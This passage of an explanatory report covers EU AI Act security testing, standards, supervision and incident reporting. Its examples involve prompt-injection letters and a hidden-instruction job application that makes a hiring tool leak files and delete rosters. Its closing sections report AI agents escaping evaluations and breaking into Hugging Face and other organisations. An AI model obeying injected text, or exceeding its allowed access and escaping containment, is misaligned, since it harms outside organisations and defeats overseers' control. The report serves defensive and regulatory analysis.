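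A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is more explicit that providers choose the threshold. According to CEN-CENELEC's summary, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A criterion is objective in this sense if two assessors with the same results would reach the same answer. "At most 2 per cent of malicious letters succeed" is objective, but so is "at most 40 per cent", which would be absurdly lenient for triage. The drafts can therefore help show whether a company met its own criterion, but somebody still has to judge whether that criterion was strict enough.

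The company should at least set the criterion before it sees the results. Otherwise it could measure a success rate of 6 per cent, then set the limit at 7 per cent and pass.

prEN 18282 also allows exceptions. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary, because a company that rents its language model cannot inspect the parameters for a backdoor, and a rule that required it to do so would exclude every rented model. But the draft's principle leaves open whether a technique is unattainable when it is merely expensive.

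A justification is convincing if it explains why the usual technique is unavailable and shows that the alternative meets the same acceptance criterion. For example, if the company cannot inspect the rented model, it could test the model with thousands of suspicious phrases and obtain the publisher's test results. Stating only that inspection was impossible would explain the gap without reducing the risk.

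All 18 requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues found in Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, prescribe processes. A provider could complete and document every one and still have a filter that any determined patient can get past.

### Where the standards stand

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means an authority must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless it has evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance in another way.

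A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard for citation only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the AI Act.

By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard that had been adopted and become applicable. It covers quality management, meaning the way a provider organises its work, and creates no presumption that a system resists attack. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October. A list from the Luxembourg portal Portail Qualité shows that the standards on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight are still under development.

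The German comment period for CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard ended on 15 July 2026. A catalogue entry gives its publication date as 12 January 2027 and marks it as not harmonised. If the Commission then took three months to review it, as it did for the quality standard, the presumption of conformity would be available from about mid-April 2027. That would leave the triage company less than eight months before its duties start on 2 December 2027, and a technical standard may well take longer to review.

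Even then, the presumption would not extend to ordinary IT security, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to speed up six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

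The process has also drawn complaints about openness. An inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in adopting the AI standards ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for improvements.

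Access matters to patients too, because a court may judge their case against a standard they have to buy. The German edition of the draft standard, prEN 18282, costs at least €149.80. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to prEN 18282 if the Commission cites it.

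### What makes a security test informative?

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system. A rate of two per cent could come from patients who each wrote one sentence, or from specialists who spent a month working on a copy of the system. A test report should therefore state what the testers knew, what they could change, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success.

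The evidence should also include two comparisons that companies can easily leave out. The first is how the same attacks perform with the defence switched off. If 300 malicious letters all fail against a filter, but 294 of them also fail without it, the letters were weak and the test provides almost no evidence about the filter. The second is how the filter affects ordinary letters, because a filter that blocked every letter would also stop every attack.

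#### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, a tester who knows the defence tries several inputs, scores how close each came to success, changes the best ones and tries again. For example, a tester who notices that the triage filter blocks the word "instruction" might replace it with "local protocol", then change the next phrase the filter blocks.

Without this step, an attack used in a test can fail even though the model is still vulnerable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image models. Standard attacks alter an image by following the gradient, which indicates the small changes that most increase the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient misleading or useless, so these attacks failed to find images that would fool the model, although such images still existed. Attacks designed to work around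 this defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences for language models, adapting their attacks with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. A company that uses only one of these methods may conclude that its defence is strong when the method was too limited to break it.

Adaptive tests cost more than a fixed list of attacks, and their results are harder to compare because a skilled tester may succeed where another gives up. The company can use a fixed list to check quickly that an update hasn't broken anything, but it should base its claim of resistance on adaptive tests. It should also report how much effort it took to find each weakness, because one that took an expert three weeks to find is less urgent than one that a student found in an hour, at least until someone publishes it.

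#### The whole system

Suppose malicious letters mislead the triage model 8 per cent of the time, and nurses correct 80 per cent of wrong rankings. Multiplying the rates suggests that 1.6 per cent of the letters (8 × 0.2) would succeed. But a letter that misleads the model by describing crushing chest pain may also mislead the nurse. If nurses correct only 40 per cent of the wrong rankings these letters cause, 4.8 per cent of the letters would succeed, three times the estimate.

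The company can find this out only by testing the model and the nurses together, preferably on a simulated busy shift. prEN 18282 includes "composite and red-team testing" for such combinations. The draft also defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions, which could include a winter night with two nurses and forty patients. A test on a quiet afternoon would probably overstate how well the nurses perform on a busy shift.

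#### Outside testers and repeated tests

A company's own engineers know its system best, but they may stop looking for flaws once the system passes its tests. Outside testers have less reason to stop, but they often lack the design documents and have to start by working out what the engineers could have told them. Outside testing is most useful if the company shares those documents, agrees with the testers beforehand on what counts as success, and lets them report unfavorable results.

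Tests also go out of date. prEN 18282 has a clause on "life cycle triggers", events in a system's life that call for testing. For the triage system, these should include newly published attacks and new versions of the rented language model, even if the company has changed nothing. The company should repeat some old attacks to check that earlier protections still work, and add new ones to find gaps.

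To estimate the success rate after a repair, testers need new letters that the engineers have not seen. Suppose 5 of 300 letters succeed, and the company adjusts the filter to block those five. If the same 300 letters now all fail, the result shows only that the repair worked on the letters it was made for.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Let p be the true probability that an attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean result, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

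p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, p is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means. For other numbers of attempts, p is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Even a low success rate per attempt can leave a system vulnerable, because an attacker may try more than once. If the rate is 1 per cent, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

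| Test attempts, all failed | Highest rate that fits (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. A defence that stops all 300 attempts may be perfect, but the test doesn't prove that it is.

Small tests are also a poor way to choose between products. If 4 of 200 letters get past one filter and 8 of 200 get past another, chance could easily explain the difference, even though the second filter missed twice as many. The 95 per cent ranges overlap, at about 0.6 to 5 per cent for the first filter and 1.7 to 7.7 per cent for the second.

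#### Why real attackers break the assumption

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but attackers learn from their failures. An attacker might fail 99 times, discover a phrase on the hundredth attempt that works half the time, and then succeed about fifty times in the next hundred. The average success rate over the first hundred attempts would have given little warning of this. Attackers also share what they find, so other patients can use a method that one patient discovers.

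Attackers also choose their targets. If the filter handles English well and Portuguese badly, a test in which 95 per cent of the letters are in English will produce a reassuring average that does not reflect how the filter performs against an attacker who writes in Portuguese.

The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose they write 300 letters by rewording 30 ideas ten times each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. This amounts to only 30 independent attempts, so if none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. Automated tools make this mistake easy because they can produce thousands of letters from a handful of ideas. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

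Dependence between attempts can also help the defender, as it seems to have done in the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates calculated from the success rate of a single attempt can therefore be too high or too low, so a company should directly measure the attacker's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 adaptive attempts.

### Measuring leakage

Tests for leaked training data need different statistics, because average accuracy can hide a serious leak. In a hypothetical example, two models are each trained on the records of 200,000 patients. An attacker tries to distinguish people whose records were in the training data from an equal number whose records were not.

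| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack can do | Slightly better than guessing for everybody | Certain about 20% of members, guesses the rest |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Members found at 0.1% false alarms | About 0.12% | About 20% |
| Number of patients found | About 240 | About 40,000 |

In model A, the attack correctly flags 55 per cent of members and wrongly flags 45 per cent of non-members. An attacker who wants few false alarms has to ignore nearly all the flags, and about 200 of the remaining 440 would still be wrong. The insurer in the earlier example could hardly act on those flags, whereas in model B it could act on tens of thousands.

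Measuring the false alarm rate also requires a large test. If the attack wrongly flags none of 500 non-members, the true rate could still be 0.6 per cent, six times the intended limit of 0.1 per cent. Supporting that limit takes about 3,000 non-members with no false alarms. The non-members must also resemble the members. If all the members came in before 2025 and all the non-members later, the attack might only be detecting a change in how doctors write.

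A low overall identification rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular group. Suppose an attack identifies 1,000 of the 200,000 patients, or 0.5 per cent. If 300 of them belong to a group of 1,000 people with a rare blood disorder, the rate for that group is 30 per cent. The company should therefore publish the rates for the most exposed groups, although it may need to combine very small groups into broader categories so that the published audit doesn't identify people.

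An audit can also catch false claims about differential privacy. Rearranging the earlier limit on the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F gives a minimum for the privacy budget ε:

ε ≥ ln(T ÷ F)

If an attack finds 5 per cent of members at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the test was large enough to rule out chance, a company that advertised ε = 1 has probably made a mistake in its software or calculation. An attack that finds only 0.2 per cent of members at the same false alarm rate is consistent with ε = 1 but doesn't prove it, because a stronger attack might find more.

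### Proposals for better evidence

#### Standards for particular uses

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that a general standard cannot specify a useful robustness test, because the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. It distinguishes what should stay stable ("robustness of what") from which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

It compares two published studies of image models that detect disease. One model detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and then tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well their model separated ill patients from healthy ones before and after the attacks or the switch to American images. Neither test could replace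 the other. For example, the tuberculosis model might work well on American patients and still fail if somebody altered an image.

The paper proposes keeping general standards for shared principles and adding standards for particular fields that list the disturbances that matter in each. The standards bodies would also run a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute methods and experience.

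The European Commission's in-house scientists prefer a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only when strictly necessary. They also want the general requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses, but *Lost in Vagueness* calls this combination hardly feasible. The practical objection to more standards is that the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the general ones. A list of known disturbances is also less useful against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can look for something that isn't on it.

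The repository is the most promising part because it could start before new standards are ready. But providers have an incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass. The standards bodies should require contributors to report the attacks that defeated a method, or the repository may fill up with easy tests.

#### Verification

Formal verification replaces a sample of test cases with a proof about all cases of a certain kind. Suppose a simple triage model calculates a score as 0.02 × pulse − 0.03 × blood pressure and moves anyone above −1 to level 2. A patient has a pulse of 100 and a blood pressure of 120, and an attacker can change each by up to 5. The highest possible score is 0.02 × 105 − 0.03 × 115, or −1.35, which is below −1. No change within the limits can therefore move the patient to level 2.

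Software can follow such ranges through a neural network, layer by layer. The calculated ranges usually grow wider than the true ones, and in a large network they may become too wide to prove anything. For a doctor's letter, even defining the range of changes is hard.

Verification works much better for the simple parts around the model. The fixed rule sends patients with dangerously low blood pressure to level 1. Because the model can return only five levels, the company can check all five and prove that the rule overrides each of them. However, the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. It doesn't show that the limit is right for a small child, whose normal blood pressure is lower, or that the reading is correct if someone has tampered with the monitor.

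#### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. Engineers have long used assurance cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues propose them for language models and give two examples, one for ordinary text and one for code. They also add a layer for updating the argument as risks change.

For triage, the main claim might be that manipulated letters seriously delay fewer than one other patient a year.

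| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 manipulated letters arrive each year | Incident records from similar hospitals | Somebody publishes a phrase that works |
| At most 2% of them succeed | No success in 150 independent attempts | A new model version, or a new kind of attack |
| At most half the successes seriously delay a sicker patient | A simulation based on past shifts | The department becomes busier |

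These figures give at most 50 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5 patients a year, which supports the claim. If a published phrase raises the number of letters to 500, the maximum rises to 5 patients a year, even if the filter works as well as before. The hospital can therefore see from the argument that it should watch the assumed number of letters, which it could not learn from a test report alone.

The main objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want its argument to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that work on the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway". A long document full of evidence can make such an assumption harder to notice.

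Assurance cases can also make weak numbers look more precise than they are. The figure of 50 letters counts only attacks that hospitals discovered, and successful attacks are the hardest to discover. The column on what would defeat each claim gives some protection against both problems, especially if someone with no stake in the sale fills it in. For a high-risk system, an assurance case is worth the effort when it leads the company to look for evidence against its claims. If it only rearranges existing documents, the company should spend the money on another week of testing instead.

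### A constructed comparison of two defences

Suppose the hospital must choose between two defences against malicious letters. Both are invented, and so are all their scores.

The *filter* reads each letter and blocks suspicious ones. The company trained it on letters about 20,000 former patients, and it needs 90 days of stored letters to recognise repeated attempts. The *form* is the earlier design, in which one model copies facts from the letter into fixed fields and a separate component ranks the patient. The company trained that model on the same letters with fewer passes and stores letters for 30 days.

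Testers made 600 distinct adaptive attempts against each of the two versions. They also ran both on the records of 4,000 urgent patients, about a year's worth, of whom 400 had a rare disease.

| Measure | Filter | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious letters that raised a patient's level | 6 of 600 (1%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Former patients identified at 0.1% false alarms | 3% (600 people) | 0.5% (100 people) |
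| Urgent patients ranked too low, overall | 5.0% (200) | 5.5% (220) |
| Urgent patients ranked too low, rare diseases | 6% (24 of 400) | 11% (44 of 400) |
| Letters in storage at any time | About 4,900 | About 1,600 |

The filter stops more attacks than the form, and the difference is probably not due to chance. But with 50 malicious letters a year, it would prevent only about one more successful attack. The larger medical difference arises because the form has no suitable field for some rare diseases. Each year it ranks 20 more urgent patients too low than the filter does, all of them from the same small group. This is easy to miss in the overall error rate, which is only half a percentage point higher.

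The filter is worse for privacy. It exposes 500 more former patients to anyone trying to learn whether they were ever in the archive, and a thief could take about 3,300 more letters.

The hospital should first try to remove burdens that don't improve security. The company could add a free-text field for unusual conditions to the form and have a nurse read the entries. It could also train the filter on invented letters and cut its storage period to 30 days. If the changed filter worked as well as before, the original would fail the necessity step of the proportionality test. But attackers could use the free-text field to enter malicious text, and a filter trained on invented letters may miss real attacks, so the testers would have to attack both versions again.

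If a real trade-off remains, further tests can make the figures more precise, but they cannot establish how many misranked patients would justify storing another 3,300 letters, or whether it is fair for people with rare diseases to bear most of the burden of better privacy for everyone else. A weighted score would not avoid these questions, because someone would have to answer them to set the weights. The form would score higher if privacy were weighted heavily, and the filter would if equal treatment were.

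The tests also depend on choices the hospital made beforehand. It noticed the 20 patients only because it counted rare diseases separately, and it might have found another gap if it had done the same for people whose letters had been translated. It also had to assume a number of future attacks. At 5,000 malicious letters a year, the filter would prevent about 100 more successful attacks than the form, and stopping attacks would matter much more in the choice between them. The hospital should record these assumptions and its reasons next to the scores, so that a patient or an authority who disagrees can see exactly where they differ from the hospital.

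## Who checks the measures, and what happens after an attack?

For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own security before sale. Authorities usually step in later, often after something has gone wrong. Which authority has jurisdiction depends on whether the attack affected personal data, an essential service, a product or a general-purpose model.

### Assessment before sale

The check before sale is called the "conformity assessment". Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools, credit-scoring systems and most other systems listed in Annex III carry it out themselves, under a procedure called internal control. A hiring tool's maker, for example, checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows compliance with rules such as Article 15, and that it built the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration, adds the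 CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database, and it doesn't have to show the test results to anyone outside the company before sale.

An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part in two main cases:

- *Biometric systems, such as face recognition.* The provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. As long as neither covers cybersecurity, it needs a notified body.
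- *Products whose own safety law requires an outside assessment.* Many medical devices belong here, probably including the triage system. The notified body can examine the training data, demand more tests or run its own.

The hiring tool and the triage system could therefore contain the same language model, and an outsider would check only the triage system.

Internal control is cheap and fast. Speed matters for security because a substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a long wait for an outside assessor could leave users with a version that attackers already know how to fool. According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers also still have little experience with AI.

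The weakness of internal control is that the company chooses the acceptance criterion and the testers, and earns money only if the product passes. A company with a lenient criterion could sign the same declaration as one with a strict criterion.

Outside assessment doesn't always solve this problem, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, although it had to act on signs that the devices might not comply. A notified body that only reads documents could likewise miss a weak filter. For hiring tools, a few weeks of attacks by independent testers would probably reveal more than an outside review of paperwork.

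### Supervision after sale

National market surveillance authorities supervise high-risk systems already on the market. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they get full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a triage system, the source code would rarely show whether the system complies, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. An authority would usually learn more by attacking the running system. If it finds a risk, it can order the company to repair, withdraw or recall the product.

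Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For example, an equality body might suspect that the hardened X-ray model misses more fractures in patients over 80. It could ask for a test that reports results by age, which the company may never have run.

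Since 2018, data protection authorities have been able to enter premises, inspect equipment and personal data, and prohibit processing, whether or not a system is high-risk.

| Supervisor | Area | Highest fine for security failures |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, AI Act | High-risk AI systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Market surveillance authority, Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products | €15 million or 2.5% |
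| Data protection authority | Personal data | €10 million or 2% under Article 32 of the GDPR; €20 million or 4% under its Article 5 |
| NIS2 authority | Essential entities, such as large hospitals | €10 million or 2%, or more if national law allows |
| AI Office | General-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two figures normally applies. The AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies that break the rules on high-risk systems, so a triage company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The GDPR and the AI Act let each country decide how far to fine public bodies such as public hospitals.

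### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, but as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains, the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials may also question company staff.

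The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating models and fining providers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, parameters and computers that run the model, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may appoint independent experts after checking, among other things, whether they had a contract with a provider in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond, and the Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine.

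The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. This stops the provider from preparing for the test, but it removes records that could expose an intruder who used the evaluators' access. The evaluators therefore need to keep their own secure log.

These powers are broad for a small office. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter more than the extra staff, because an outside evaluator can't ask about an incident that nobody has mentioned.

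### One attack and its reporting deadlines

Suppose a hospital uses the hiring tool to recruit nurses and runs it on its own servers. In January 2028, a criminal gang submits an application with hidden instructions. The tool sends 3,000 applicants' files to an outside address and deletes the duty rosters, which it should never have been able to access. The hospital cancels operations for two days. The tampering also made the tool lower the rankings of applicants over fifty, and the hospital has already rejected some of them.

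The hospital discovers the attack at 9:00 on Tuesday 11 January and phones the maker at once. The maker releases a repair on 20 January. If everyone reports as late as the law allows, the timeline looks like this:

| Deadline | Report | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 12 January, 9:00 (24 hours) | Hospital's early warning | National cyber response team or authority | NIS2 |
| Same time | Maker's early warning | Response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Cyber Resilience Act |
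| Friday 14 January, 9:00 (72 hours) | Hospital's fuller notification | As for its early warning | NIS2 |
| Same time | Maker's fuller notification | As for its early warning | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Same time | Hospital's notification of a personal data breach | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Wednesday 26 January (15 days) | Maker's report of a serious incident | Market surveillance authority | AI Act |
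| Thursday 3 February (14 days after the repair) | Maker's final report on the exploited vulnerability | As for its early warning | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Monday 14 February (one month after the fuller notification) | Hospital's final report | As for its early warning | NIS2 |

The hospital must also tell the applicants "without undue delay" if the leak puts them at high risk, which is likely if the files include home addresses and identity documents.

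All the deadlines in the timeline are upper limits. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the maker must report a serious incident in the country where it occurred, immediately and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone dies. Two days of cancelled operations are serious but reversible, so the 15-day limit probably applies here. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for not reporting at €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

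If the same attack happened today, the GDPR and Cyber Resilience Act deadlines would apply, and so would the NIS2 deadlines in countries that have adopted the laws needed to implement it. The AI Act deadline would not apply until December 2027.

The triage system would have a different timeline. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it because it is a medical device, and its maker reports harm to health under the medical device rules. The AI Act adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights.

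Some attacks trigger no report. A letter in white type that moves one patient up the queue probably isn't a personal data breach, doesn't disrupt the hospital and may injure nobody. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), incident reports are meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns. But authorities could miss a pattern of fifty small manipulations in fifty hospitals. The triage company could see it if hospitals told it about odd rankings, so hospitals should include a duty to report them in their contracts.

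### Attempts to merge the reports

The AI Act already removes some duplicate reporting. Providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws must report only violations of fundamental rights under the Act. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance also explains how AI Act reports relate to NIS2 and the rules for banks and critical infrastructure.

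The Commission's broader Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would go further by creating a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. It would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. In the example, the hospital would have until Saturday 15 January. Parliament and the member states have not agreed on the proposal, so the current deadlines still apply.

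A single form would save time during an emergency, but the hospital would still have to decide which law's threshold the attack had crossed. The entry point would also be an attractive target because it would hold reports about unrepaired weaknesses.

### When authorities disagree

Two authorities can apply their own laws correctly and still make conflicting demands of a company. For example, the triage filter needs 90 days of stored letters to recognise repeated attempts. A market surveillance authority might find that the filter misses too many slow attacks with only 30 days of letters, while the data protection authority might find that keeping everyone's letters for 90 days is more than security needs.

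The law requires authorities to communicate with each other, but no body has general power to settle their disagreements. A market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must inform the bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. Under NIS2, a cybersecurity authority must tell the data protection authority about security failures that may involve a personal data breach. If the data protection authority has already fined the hospital, the NIS2 authority can't fine it again for the same conduct. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls on authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretations. Market surveillance authorities can ask the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts for technical support, according to a recital on EUR-Lex.

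In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining GDPR compliance must consult the data protection authority and may not contradict its decision. The same reasoning should apply to market surveillance, so the market surveillance authority couldn't approve 90 days of storage after the data protection authority had rejected it. But it could still decide that the filter is too weak with only 30 days of storage. The company would then have to change the product, for example by keeping counts of similar letters and deleting the text. If no version satisfied both authorities, the company couldn't lawfully sell the system for that use.

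### Enforcement so far

Data protection authorities have acted against AI companies mostly over the legal basis for using data and the information given to users. The best-known case that also involved security followed a software fault in March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because the company had not notified it of the breach, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Even if the fine had been upheld, the case would have revealed little about how authorities judge defences against poisoning or prompt injection, because the fault was an ordinary bug.

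#### Agents that left their test environments

The first large test of the AI Act's security rules came when AI agents attacked other organisations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents in one of its internal evaluations. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

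At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Google made a similar disclosure in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model got into three companies' systems after guessing login details that it believed were within the scope of its test.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores the request receives a second one, then risks a fine.

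*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

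#### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on a dispute over whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argued that the Act clearly doesn't cover testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the rules in the testing phase, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU.

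The Commission's position makes practical sense, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for damage outside its laboratory by calling the work a test. The Act's text supports that position less well. Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test the agents on Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market.

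The Commission also told Soares that duties for the most advanced models run "across the entire lifecycle", from the start of the main training run. This reading fits the aim of preventing large-scale harm but is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing. The exemption may also apply differently to OpenAI's two models. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the exemption covered it.

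#### Which incidents must companies report?

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that the first report should state what the provider knows and what is still missing, so an unfinished investigation does not justify delaying it.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not report a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers claimed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI described the tasks as harmless and could not confirm the claim.

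The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. It defines a serious incident by a list of harms, such as death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. A model that escapes but is caught before it damages anything may therefore not count, though engineers could learn as much from that case as from a disaster. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, whatever the damage, would be easier to apply.

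#### A duty to resist outsiders

Most of the cybersecurity duties in the AI Act are designed to protect models from outside attackers. In these incidents, models carried out the attacks, so securing OpenAI's model against theft wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. Article 15 fits even less well, since it covers only high-risk systems, and these were general-purpose models under test.

The AI Office seems to read "security" broadly enough to include containment. According to Constantin, it asks in its requests whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That is a reasonable question under Article 55, which covers a model's infrastructure. The separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is a firmer basis for it, because the Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. That duty would let the AI Office ask why an agent under test could reach the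 internet.

Harshvardhan Pandit, another researcher quoted by Soares, suggests that regulators could restrict internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. He also warns that a provider can respond to an order by saying it has replaced the model. An order covering the test environment would avoid this, since the next model would probably run there too.

### More capacity for testing

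Authorities can use these powers well only if they can test advanced systems. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the European Commission promises to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they enter the EU market. It also plans a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors, including health, can test AI systems. The Commission and ENISA plan a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity work.

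Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticises the plan for consisting mostly of recommendations and points to Europe's reliance on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Office's power to demand access reduces that reliance when models are being evaluated, but it doesn't give a hospital or a national authority the right to use a model for its own defence.

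The testing platform could help the hospital more directly. Few hospitals can afford specialists to attack a triage system for a month, and a shared team could apply what it learned at one hospital to the next. But the tests would need realistic referral letters. If every hospital uploaded real ones, the platform would become a large new archive of patients' illnesses, so the testers should use invented letters wherever these reveal the same weaknesses.
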